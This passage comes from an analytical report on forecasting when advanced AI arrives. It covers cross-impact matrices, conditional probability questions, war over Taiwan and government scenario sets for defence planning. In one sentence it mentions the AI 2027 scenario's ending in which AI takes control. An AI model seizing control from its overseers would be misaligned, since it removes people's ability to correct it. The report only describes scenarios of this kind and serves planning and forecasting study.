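If the same expert also gives automated research a 60 per cent chance overall, that contradicts the other answers. The overall chance is a weighted average of 20 and 50 per cent, so it can't be higher than 50, however unlikely a crash is. If the expert is sure about the 60 per cent and the 30 per cent chance of a crash, one of the other two answers has to change. Raising the chance of automated research without a crash to 77 per cent would remove the contradiction. So would raising the chance after a crash to 83 per cent, but then a crash would make automation more likely, which is presumably not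 what the expert meant.

Gordon's limits would not catch this mistake. If automated research has a 60 per cent chance and a crash has a 30 per cent chance, the limits allow any probability of automated research after a crash, including 20 per cent. The contradiction shows up only because the expert also gave a probability for automated research without a crash, so asking about both cases is useful.

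### Weaknesses and later versions

The biggest practical problem is the number of questions. There are $n^2 - n$ for $n$ events, so 10 events need 90 answers and 40 need 1,560. The 13 AI shocks in the earlier table would need 156. Gordon warned that experts could well fall asleep before finishing, and acknowledged that nobody had shown that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones.

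Considering shocks only in pairs can also mislead. Suppose that a crash cuts the chance of automated research from 41 to 20 per cent, and that losing Taiwan's chips does the same. If both happen, the simulation applies both reductions and gets about 8 per cent. But if losing the chips lowers the chance mainly by causing the crash, the simulation counts much of the same effect twice, and the chance should be closer to 20 per cent. Asking about every group of three would fix this problem but require far more questions.

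Statisticians doubted the method early on. *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (Jackson and Lawton, 1976) describes which sets of probabilities are possible and suggests replacing the simulation with upper and lower limits on the chance that several events happen together. These limits can be far apart. If we know only that a crash has a 30 per cent chance and automated research has a 41 per cent chance, the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 30 per cent. Multiplying the two to get 12.3 per cent assumes that they are independent.

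The early versions also determined only whether events happened by some year, not when, but researchers soon added timing. The easiest way to include links between shocks in the previous section's simulation is to change the hazard rates during a run. When one shock arrives, the program multiplies the rates of the shocks that haven't arrived yet and draws new dates for them.

In the running example, suppose the accelerator makes the decelerator arrive at three times its usual rate, perhaps because fast progress frightens governments into passing a law to slow it. The chance that AI crosses the threshold within four years then falls from 19 to 13 per cent. The chance that the baseline date is right stays at 22 per cent, because this link has no effect until the first shock arrives.

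Roponen and Salo cut the number of questions in half. They ask how many times more likely one event becomes if another happens:

$$C = \frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(A)} = \frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B)}$$

This number is the same in both directions. In the invented case, a crash multiplies the chance of automated research by 0.20/0.41, or about 0.49, so automated research must also multiply the chance of a crash by about 0.49, lowering it from 30 to about 15 per cent. Experts can also skip pairs they think have no useful connection.

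They tested the method with the Finnish Defence Forces, which wanted to know how 3D printing might affect its supply of spare parts by 2035. Experts chose 11 uncertain factors with three possible outcomes each, which makes 177,147 combinations. The experts rated the links from −3 to 3, and the program converted these ratings into multipliers from one third to 3.

Some of the experts' ratings implied impossible probabilities. For example, they implied that stable growth in the industry would raise the chance of some levels of printing cost without lowering the chance of any other. The program looked for a consistent set of probabilities that fitted the ratings as closely as possible. That set gave a 41 per cent chance that 3D printing would matter little for spare parts in both peace and crisis.

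This saves the experts a lot of work, but some of the resulting probabilities may be ones that none of them would accept. There are also far more combinations than expert answers, so many different sets of probabilities can fit those answers equally well. Which set the program reports depends partly on where its search starts, so a planner shouldn't put much weight on the probability of any single combination.

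Other versions don't use probabilities. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a method from 2006 in which analysts rate how strongly each state of a system promotes or inhibits every other, then look for stable combinations. If plentiful money promotes fast AI progress and fast progress attracts money, then plentiful money with fast progress is stable, and so is little money with slow progress. Plentiful money with slow progress is unstable because investors would eventually leave. The method is good for finding consistent futures, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are, and an unstable combination could easily last long enough to matter to a planner.

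### Ten probabilities multiplied together

Some forecasters multiply a chain of conditional probabilities instead of filling in a whole matrix. The best-known example for AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. It puts the chance of AGI by 2043 at 0.4 per cent, whereas the contest's judges put it at between about 10 and 45 per cent.

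They counted AGI as transformative only if it could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for about $25 an hour or less, and companies had deployed it on a large scale. They estimated the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
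| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The first five steps multiply to about 1.1 per cent, so the estimate would be low even without shocks. The last five, which cover the shocks, multiply to 38 per cent and cut the estimate by more than half.

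Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their shock factors on rough reasoning about how one event affects the chance of another. They thought that computers able to think and talk would make people fear for their jobs, so governments would be more likely to regulate. They also thought that advanced AI might advise people to slow down. For depressions, they assumed one every 200 years, or about a 10 per cent chance in 20 years, and a 50 per cent chance that a depression would delay AGI past 2043.

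"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" acknowledges that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. It argues that the result is fair because its steps don't assume any particular design for AGI, and because each probability assumes success in the earlier steps. For example, its estimate of the chance of huge growth in chip production would have been much lower if it had not assumed that AGI was on its way.

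Critics objected that the chain included events that could derail AI progress but none that could put it back on course. One critic suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an investment boom, and an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. If each had a 5 per cent chance of rescuing a future that would otherwise miss the deadline, the overall probability would rise from 0.4 to about 14 per cent; with a 1 per cent chance each, it would rise to about 3 per cent. The authors accepted that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

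That reply concedes a lot. The critic did admit that rescue is harder if AI would otherwise miss the deadline by decades, so 5 per cent may be too high. But when the starting estimate is 0.4 per cent, even a very unlikely route that the chain leaves out can add more probability than the whole chain does.

Critics also argued that the steps were too closely related to treat as separate requirements. Better algorithms need fewer chips, for example, so success in one area can make up for failure in another. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by multiplying five 50 per cent chances. That gives about 3 per cent, but the correct answer for normally distributed quantities is 50 per cent.

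The authors replied that they had used conditional probabilities and considered a wide range of possible chip needs. This answers the objection for the chip step, where they gave separate odds for different levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion. It is a weaker answer for the steps on algorithms and learning, which AI still has to pass one by one.

Conditional probabilities are also hard to estimate, because people tend to picture today's world with one thing changed. The war factor relied heavily on Taiwan's importance for making chips. But by that point in the chain, the world has already expanded chip production enormously, probably in many countries, so losing Taiwan would matter less. The authors called this a great criticism and said their odds of a derailment over Taiwan were perhaps too high.

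Critics also pointed out that a war makes AGI harder to build but not impossible. The authors replied that they had never claimed otherwise. Their 70 per cent was the chance that no war would delay AGI beyond 2043, and they thought most wars would not delay it that long.

However, that makes the war factor depend on how early AGI would have arrived in peacetime. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years. If the peacetime dates are spread evenly over those five years, a war that delays AGI by three years pushes 60 per cent of them past the deadline. If they are spread evenly over twenty years, the same delay pushes back only 15 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers, but a reader who is more optimistic about the technology should also raise the chance of avoiding a derailment.

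Nobody can score the estimate until 2043, but it now looks much too low. Its authors and their main critic agreed that they disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself. One author expected that AI would have to become far more capable before it sped up research dramatically, because the tasks it was bad at would hold everything back. Since then, METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI that still can't carry out a whole research project well.

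Forecasts have moved the same way. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported slightly earlier dates in August 2026, and the AI Futures Project's November dates were much earlier still. Even Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation falls before the contest's 2043 deadline. Not all of these forecasts require cheap robots, which could still take a long time, so they don't prove that AI will meet the contest's definition by then. But odds below 1 per cent would be very hard to defend today.

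### War over Taiwan and the arrival of advanced AI

A war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI, before the Chinese or US government takes advanced AI seriously. China has wanted control of Taiwan since long before anyone worried about AGI. Some analysts think its military wants to be ready for a war by 2027, its centenary, though readiness isn't a decision to attack. China's leaders may also feel that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken their position later. Many AI forecasts that mention a war over Taiwan instead treat it as a fight about AI. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, China considers an invasion or blockade because the United States is ahead in compute.

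The later AI arrives, the more time there is for a war to start first. A war that cut off the supply of chips would also delay AI, so wars will be more common than average in futures where AI arrives late. A navy that plans for slow AI progress therefore shouldn't assume the extra years will be peaceful.

AI progress could also make war more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that a country whose rival was about to build AGI might fear losing its exports, military power and place in the world, and might attack while it still could. Export controls could add to the danger, because China has less to lose from a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories if it already can't buy their best chips.

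To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the hazard rate of war is 0.03 a year until AI companies automate AI research, and 0.10 a year afterward. The chance of war within ten years is then 26 per cent if they never automate it and 55 per cent if they do so after three years. A forecaster who uses one fixed rate for war would miss the link between automation and war.

AI progress could also make war less likely. As long as China depends on Taiwanese chips for its own AI, faster progress gives it more to lose. AI might help Taiwan defend itself with cheap drones, or alarm both governments enough that they negotiate. A leader who expects AI to strengthen their country's position may also prefer to wait. There isn't good evidence about which of these effects is largest. The argument that AI raises the risk of war seems somewhat stronger if one country is clearly pulling ahead, because the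 other has a reason to act quickly.

A forecaster should consider separately how a war would affect AI progress and how AI affects the chance of war. A war could change when advanced AI arrives even if AI played no part in causing it, and fear of AI could start a war that does little to slow AI down.

### Asking conditional questions

The simplest way to find out what people think about such links is to ask them conditional questions. For Taiwan, a forecaster might ask:

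- What is the chance that China invades or blockades Taiwan before 2029?
- If it does, what is the chance that AI can do the job of a top AI researcher by the end of 2032?
- If it doesn't, what is that chance?
- Ignoring Taiwan, what is that chance overall?

The last question is meant to catch contradictions, as in the case of the crash. It is better to ask it well apart from the others, or the expert may calculate the answer from them. The forecaster can also ask for the conditional probability in the other direction. In the earlier case, an expert who says that automated research would leave a 25 per cent chance of a crash contradicts their other answers, which imply about 15 per cent.

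Both events need checkable criteria, including how long a blockade must last to count. The period for the first event should normally end before the period for the second begins. The example above breaks this rule slightly, because AI could reach the target before 2029 and a war could follow. A careful forecaster would add the condition that AI has not reached the target by the start of 2029, and ask for the chance that it does so in the following four years. It may also help to ask people to imagine 100 futures in which the war happens and say in how many of them AI reaches the target.

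The answers show which events people expect to occur together, but one doesn't always cause the other. An expert might give automated research a low chance after a crash because the crash would cut budgets, or because it would probably mean that AI had fallen short of expectations. In the second case, a government rescue of the companies wouldn't bring automated research much sooner. A planner considering intervention should ask experts how likely automated research would be if the government prevented the crash, and why.

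Conditional questions can also show why two people disagree. Suppose one expert gives automated research a 41 per cent chance and another gives it 29. Both might agree that the chance is 20 per cent after a stock market crash and 50 per cent without one, and differ only because the first puts the chance of a crash at 30 per cent and the second at 70. It would then be more useful for them to discuss the stock market than AI.

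From a list of 13 shocks, a forecaster can usually pick the few that would change the plan most and ask what would make each of them much more or less likely, instead of asking about all 156 ordered pairs. The main drawback is that a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If a crash has a 30 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of forecasts of what would follow one can't be scored, so it takes many such questions to find out who is good at answering them.

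## Building a small set of scenarios from many possible shocks

Planners can think carefully about only a few of the thousands of futures a computer can simulate. Scenarios are coherent accounts of possible futures, written to test plans rather than to make predictions. Choosing which ones to write is the hard part, because even a short list of shocks allows a huge number of futures.

Five shocks that may or may not happen give $2^5$, or 32, combinations. If the order matters too, there are many more. The number of ways to pick $k$ shocks out of five and put them in order is $5!/(5-k)!$, so the total is

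$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\frac{5!}{(5-k)!} = 1+5+20+60+120+120 = 326$$

The 13 AI shocks in the earlier table give 8,192 possible combinations, or about 17 billion if we count the order in which they occur, even before we assign dates.

### Striking out what can't happen together

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, is a systematic way to shrink such a list. Analysts choose the factors that matter and give each one a few possible outcomes. They then check each pair of outcomes from different factors and discard every combination containing a pair that can't coexist.

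Suppose the five shocks are automated AI research, a financing collapse, a war that stops Taiwan's chip production, an international pause and a state crash programme. Each can either happen or not, which gives 32 combinations. Governments can't pause AI and rush to build it at the same time, so the analyst removes the 8 combinations that include both. A pause also seems incompatible with the war, because the governments that would have to sign it are fighting each other. Of the 8 combinations that include both a pause and the war, 4 have already been removed, so removing the other 4 leaves 20.

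Comparing pairs of outcomes saves no work with only five yes-or-no factors, which have 40 pairs and just 32 combinations. The method is useful for bigger problems, such as six factors with five outcomes each, which have 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

Analysts should strike out only impossible pairs, not unlikely ones. In the earlier invented example, a market crash and automated research had a 6 per cent chance of both happening. Someone who struck out that pair because a crash makes automation less likely would leave out a future worth considering.

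The method also handles time badly. It produces end states rather than sequences of events, as *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) points out. A pause and a crash programme can't coexist, but a pause could collapse in 2029 and a crash programme could start in 2030. Of the 326 histories, 212 contain both shocks, so ruling out the pair removes a quarter of the combinations but nearly two thirds of the histories. *Polyscene* instead applies such rules at every step of a story. In its simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, a cartel can impose an embargo and later split up, but the embargo can't continue after the split. The equivalent rule for AI would be that a crash programme can't start until any pause has ended.

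### The British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science has built two sets of AI scenarios using morphological analysis and expert workshops. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) presents the first set, developed in 2023 with advice from more than 70 experts. They listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors both very important and very uncertain. These were AI's capability, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

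The office gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. It admitted that this was unrealistic but said it was necessary to limit the number of combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and experts then voted to help choose the five most diverse and interesting.

The vote for variety influenced which five scenarios were chosen. Experts thought very capable AI fitted best with a world in which big companies control access to it, yet one of the final scenarios, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", has very capable systems that anybody can download. Including a surprising combination is sensible in a set meant for testing plans, but it means that the number of scenarios of a given kind doesn't indicate how likely that kind is.

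The June 2026 update separates job losses from the use of AI, which makes six critical uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5. It seems to have revised the old set of scenarios instead of repeating the whole elimination, since four of its five scenarios are based on earlier ones. Across the five, progress in AI capability slows, continues or takes off.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
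|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores are from the main text, and a few differ slightly from those in the office's charts and annex. A score of 1 is the lowest plausible outcome for 2030, not a low level in absolute terms. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at cybersecurity.

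The set has obvious gaps. The only scenario with a capability score of 5 has a security score of 1, so planners can't use the set to explore very fast progress with AI that stays under control. The 2023 set had such a scenario, but the office merged it with one about AI that nobody controls.

The office also left out any action by the British government, so that departments could test their own policies. That is reasonable, but in both slow scenarios the slowdown comes from technical limits, a shortage of data or a shortage of compute, and neither includes a law or treaty that slows AI development. A planner who wants to study the effects of a pause has to add one to the scenario.

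Shocks do appear in the scenarios as part of the stories. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 cuts credit and business investment and ruins many start-ups, though large technology companies survive and Britain avoids a recession. In Open Frontier, a conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce, so progress slows after 2028. It also has a market correction, because customers switch to cheaper models that anyone can download and the leading developers lose value.

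Both shocks therefore occur only in worlds where AI progress is slow. None of the other three scenarios has a market crash or a war that cuts off chips before 2030. A reader could easily conclude that crashes and slow AI go together, but the crash is there only because the authors had to put it somewhere. The scenarios also don't cover a crash in an economy where AI has already replaced many workers.

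That limitation has probably mattered already. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning. Its main question was how the health system would use advanced AI, so it treated advanced AI as a given and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The two slow scenarios it dropped were the only ones with a market correction or a supply-chain conflict, although a hospital that depends on AI would presumably suffer more from a chip shortage than one that hardly uses it.

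### Branching stories and single stories

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 factors and kept nine, each framed as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. This gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The centre's staff ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines.

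Some of those decisions are debatable. The staff ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China unless AI had automated AI research, because they thought governments wouldn't otherwise treat AI as urgent enough. That rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations, and it seems too strong, because governments have raced to build many weapons that couldn't improve themselves. The staff also left out worlds in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They thought such worlds were plausible but less useful to policymakers.

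The nine factors were chosen to be as independent as possible, which ruled out anything that mainly acts by changing one of the others. This excluded a global economic crisis and a Chinese move against Taiwan, although this kind of planning should cover exactly such events. They appear only as episodes in particular scenarios. For example, an invasion of Taiwan slows the growth of compute in an ending called "Hot War".

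The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly in whether automated research brings fast progress and whether one developer or several are in the lead. The paired endings are the best feature of the set. In the scenario called "Plateau", a leading company bets everything in 2027 on a training run with five times as much compute as any public model has used. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and people settle for cheap, modest tools. In the other, the training run succeeds, a rival soon matches the new model with one that anyone can download, and hackers remove the safeguards and cause a wave of cyberattacks. The two stories are identical until the training run ends, so a reader can see how much depends on its outcome.

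Plateau also shows how quickly a scenario with specific dates can turn out wrong. It describes AI progress levelling off by late 2026 because developers run out of good data and investors lose interest. In reality, progress had sped up by then, at least at Anthropic. A plateau could still come later, but a planner using this scenario will have to move its dates.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* instead tells a single story about a fictional leading AI company, much of it month by month, which splits into two endings only near the end. In one the race with China continues and AI takes control, and in the other the developers slow down in time. The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates, but it offered the story as its best guess at the time of writing, so *AI 2027* is closer to a forecast than the British scenarios are.

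A story at that level of detail has to explain how each event leads to the next. *AI 2027* specifies how much compute the company has in a given month, what China's government knows and who makes the important decisions, so a reader who disagrees can point to the exact step. That is much harder with Take-Off, which describes the world after 2029 in detail but says little about how it got there. But *AI 2027* covers only a tiny part of the range of possible futures, and a plan that works in that story might fail if the same events came in a different order.

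Similarity between sets of scenarios is only weak evidence that they are right, because the sets may share contributors and sources. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were among the 20 experts who commented on the Centre for Future Generations' drafts. The centre also used estimates from *AI 2027* to limit how much compute its own scenarios assumed. At least two people advised both the centre and the British government.

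### Putting the same shock into several scenarios

Planners can write a few base scenarios without shocks, then insert the same shock into each, so that no shock is tied to one kind of world. GO-Science recommended a similar approach in 2023. It listed "wildcards", such as the theft and release of a leading company's models, and advised planners to try each one in every scenario, asking whether it would make that scenario more or less likely, how it would change conditions, and how well they could respond. The 2026 update keeps the exercise and lists three places to look for shocks: policies that might fail, trends that might stop, and events that nobody expects.

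Trying each shock at more than one date makes the exercise more useful. In the running example, AI is 6 years from some threshold at normal speed. Suppose there are three base scenarios (half speed, normal speed and double speed) and three shocks. Losing Taiwan's chips halves the speed for four years, a pause stops progress for two years, and automated research permanently doubles the speed. All these numbers are invented. The table shows the year in which AI crosses the threshold.

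| Shock | Slow scenario | Middle scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Chips lost in year 2 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| Chips lost in year 5 | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Pause in year 2 | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Pause in year 5 | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Automated research in year 2 | 7 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Automated research in year 5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3 |

In the slow scenario, losing the chips and pausing have the same effect, whenever they happen. In the fast scenario the date matters a great deal, because a pause in year 2 delays AI by two years but a pause in year 5 comes too late to have any effect. Automated research makes the biggest difference in the slow scenario, where it brings AI forward by up to five years. A planner who considered each shock only in the scenario where it seemed most natural would miss all of this.

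Some cells may not make sense. If progress is slow because AI has hit a technical ceiling, AI probably can't automate research in year 2, so the planner should either leave that cell out or explain how somebody got past the ceiling. The base scenarios also have to be free of shocks. Slow Burn already includes a market crash, so adding one as a shock would put two crashes in the same scenario.

Each cell can record other effects besides the crossing date. In the fast scenario, losing the chips in year 5 has no effect on when AI crosses the threshold, but by then a navy might depend on AI to plan its operations and run its drones. It could lose the ability to replace damaged computers just as a war began. In the slow scenario, the same event would hardly affect the fleet. A few sentences about each cell are enough, so planners get 18 short variations while writing only three full stories. They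 can then add a second shock to the few cells where the first one caused serious trouble.

### How scenarios can mislead

A good scenario is detailed enough to feel real, which makes it seem more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the underlying mistake the conjunction fallacy. People sometimes judge that two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, which is impossible. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability on average, even though relations could also break down without an invasion of Poland.

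Every detail added to a story makes it less likely. If a scenario has ten details, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 per cent. Yet the added details make the story more convincing to readers, because they give reasons for what happens.

This doesn't mean that the broad outcome is unlikely. *AI 2027* could be wrong about most of its details, and AI could still take over AI research in 2027 by some other route. Readers who reject the outcome because they found a mistake in the story make nearly the opposite error.

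Montgomery and Nelson (2020) describe several other biases in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper on using fictional scenarios in security planning. People anchor on the first estimate or story they meet and don't adjust enough afterwards. Giving them several scenarios helps only partly, because they often pick a favourite and anchor on that. They also find a scenario plausible if it resembles something they remember or already believe, so a story about an AI market crash may seem realistic mainly because it resembles the dot-com crash.

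Frightened people also tend to treat a possible event as a probable one. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding by Nancy Kanwisher that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely way for a war to start. Planning for surprise attacks encouraged the military to keep its weapons ready to launch at very short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. Similarly, a government that had rehearsed only AI arms races might respond to the first alarming report with a crash programme, and so start the race it feared.

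Their remedy is to change as little as possible about the expected future and avoid heroic assumptions about technology, such as the assumption that humanity will soon reach the "singularity", a point at which AI progress accelerates out of control. But a planner who followed this advice in 2020 would have left out a future that many well-informed people now take seriously, though the early dates in recent forecasts may be wrong. Rules about plausibility tend to exclude the events that scenarios are supposed to help planners prepare for.

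The British scenarios have moved in the same direction. In 2023 GO-Science treated AI that rapidly improves itself and surpasses everyone as a wildcard, possible but not likely by 2030. In 2026 rapid self-improvement became part of Take-Off, one of the five main scenarios. Even so, AI in that scenario doesn't surpass experts at virtually all cognitive tasks until 2029. If the November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues are right, progress could well be faster than in the fastest of the five scenarios.

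Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that writes out every possible story, within limits. In one test, they gave it the relations among six countries at the start of 2021 and allowed up to five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars. The program found eight outcomes that its rules allowed, which together included wars between five of the pairs. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and each appeared in at least one of the outcomes.

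In a second test, on shipping routes, the set for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships away from the Red Sea from December 2023. It missed the halts in factory production that followed in January 2024. The results are promising, but Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote the rules after these events had happened, so they knew what kinds of event would matter. A fairer test would be to publish a set now and check it in 2031. The program also can't include a type of event that nobody has put into its rules, a limitation it shares with human workshops.

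### Whether to attach probabilities

Most scenario writers avoid probabilities. The Government Office for Science left them out of the scope of its 2026 report. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving them but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about every path instead of asking which was most likely.

There are two good reasons not to attach probabilities to the scenarios. The first is that planners often treat small probabilities as zero. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of the September 2001 attacks. American agencies had received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but they found the plot highly unlikely and didn't act. Planners might also ignore a scenario labelled "5 per cent". The second reason is that probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent only when the outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, and the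 British scenarios do neither. The office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to start in one and move into another.

If scenarios come without probabilities, readers will supply their own. Some will give each of five scenarios a 20 per cent chance, which makes little sense when experts helped choose the set for its variety. Others will judge likelihood by how vivid the stories are. Scenarios without probabilities are also very hard to score afterwards, so forecasters can learn little from their mistakes.

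The best compromise is probably to attach probabilities to broad groups of futures rather than to individual stories. In the running example with one accelerator and one decelerator, the groups could be futures in which AI crosses the threshold early (47 per cent), on the baseline date (22 per cent) or late (31 per cent). The groups don't overlap, and together they cover every case in the model. A planner can write one story to illustrate each group and explain that the 31 per cent is the probability of all the late futures combined. The story about a chip war in year 3 is only one of those futures, so it is much less likely.

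If one expert gives the late group a 15 per cent probability and another gives it 50, the planner should show both numbers. A range that wide is unlikely to mislead many people, and showing it may stop them from dropping the late scenario because it seems dull.

### Whether scenario work improves judgement

The oil company Shell is the usual example of successful scenario planning. In the early 1970s its planners wrote several scenarios, including one in which oil-producing countries restricted supply. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought through that kind of disruption. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and people remember it because it worked. Companies whose scenarios missed the next crisis had less reason to publicize them.

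The experimental evidence is less clear. In studies Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. This was probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. But in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that after experts imagined several possible futures in detail, such as the break-up of Canada, they raised the probability of so many of them that the totals came to well over 100 per cent. The more open-minded experts, who were generally the better forecasters, were affected most. Abdelwahed and colleagues also describe the evidence that scenario planning reduces bias as mixed.

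The two experimental results fit together quite well, because imagining a future in detail makes people take it more seriously. That helps if they had been ignoring it, but they may end up giving too much probability to every future they imagine. Tetlock's problem is fairly easy to catch if the groups of futures don't overlap. Planners can write down a probability for each group before and after reading the scenarios, and if the second set adds up to, say, 140 per cent, they will have to decide which probabilities to lower.

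## Choosing a plan when nobody agrees on the odds

A navy that has written its scenarios still has to decide what to buy. The textbook method is to give every future a probability and choose the plan with the lowest expected loss. If plan $i$ loses $L_{ij}$ in future $j$, and that future has probability $p_j$, the plan's expected loss is

$$\sum_j p_j L_{ij}$$

This works well if people agree on the probabilities. With AI they don't, so the best plan may change with the expert.

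Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1990s and 2000s, starts from the plans instead. The aim is to find a robust plan, one that does acceptably well in many different futures. Lempert and colleagues describe this as asking which actions today will serve our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

### Testing a plan until it fails

Robust decision making grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about computer simulations of war. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, on a voyage of about two months, sceptics at RAND challenged their modelling colleagues to predict how the fighting would go before it arrived. The modellers declined because they thought their simulations were good for insight but not for prediction. Supporters of robust decision making think the sceptics asked for the wrong thing,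 because a model that can't predict a war may still help an admiral choose which ships to send.

Analysts start with one or more plans, a list of things that could change, and a measure of success. They run each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures without deciding how likely each one is. Then they search the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes, revise the plans to deal with those conditions, and run them again.

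The running example from earlier sections shows this on a small scale. AI is 6 years from some threshold at normal speed, an accelerator would double the speed, and a decelerator would halve it. Suppose a navy plans to finish upgrading its ships' computers in year 5, and the plan fails if AI crosses the threshold before then. Trying every combination of dates shows that the plan fails in only one case, when the accelerator comes in the first four years and the decelerator doesn't come until at least a year after it.

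The navy could pay for a contract clause that lets it order the shipyard to finish the upgrade within two years of the accelerator's arrival. If no decelerator comes, this clause works only if the accelerator arrives in the first two years. If it arrives in year 3, AI has 3 units left to cover and covers them by year 4.5, but the rushed upgrade isn't ready until year 5. A clause that guaranteed completion within one year would work whenever the accelerator arrived.

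The analyst then assumes instead that the accelerator arrives in year 3 and quadruples the speed. AI crosses nine months later, so even the one-year clause is too slow. To be safe in that case, the navy would have to do some of the work before it saw the accelerator.

The navy uses the odds at the end, to decide whether a fix is worth its price. Suppose that a failure would cost 100, that the one-year clause costs 10, and that the accelerator only doubles the speed. The clause is worth buying if the plan would otherwise have more than a 10 per cent chance of failing. The example's hazard rates make that chance about 34 per cent, but one expert who put it at 15 per cent and another who put it at 60 would both buy the clause, so they don't have to settle their disagreement first.

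An early RAND study applied the method to the much larger problem of whether to cut greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, or both. The model had thirty uncertain inputs. The researchers kept 1,611 futures that differed as much as possible while still reproducing the economic history of 1950 to 2000. By the middle of this century, emissions in those futures differed by up to a factor of ten. Combining the tax and subsidies held up well against the alternatives across a wide range of the futures.

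Like any method that relies on simulation, robust decision making misses shocks that the model leaves out. AI forecasters also have much less history to check their models against than the climate researchers had, so they will find it harder to rule out impossible futures. They may spend money protecting a plan against something that couldn't happen.

### Finding the assumptions behind a plan

An older method, assumption-based planning, needs only a written plan, not a computer model. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) set out the method for the US Army, which had been planning up to thirty years ahead by extending trends. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, identify those that events could plausibly break within the planning period, and decide what signs would show that one was failing. They then look for shaping actions, which make an assumption more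 or less likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

An assumption counts as important only if the plan would have to change a great deal without it. The Army's draft concept for future operations assumed that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces. Fighting alone would not have changed the concept much, so by this definition the assumption wasn't important. The draft's assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the concept would have had serious problems if they weren't.

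Dewar and colleagues agreed on a list of 23 assumptions with the people who wrote the concept, and 8 of these were unstated. They thought looking for unstated assumptions was hard but likely to be the most useful part of the work. The unstated ones included the assumption about long-range weapons and the assumption that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years. Few people in an army would want to question the second. People in a navy might be just as reluctant to ask whether it will still need large crewed ships.

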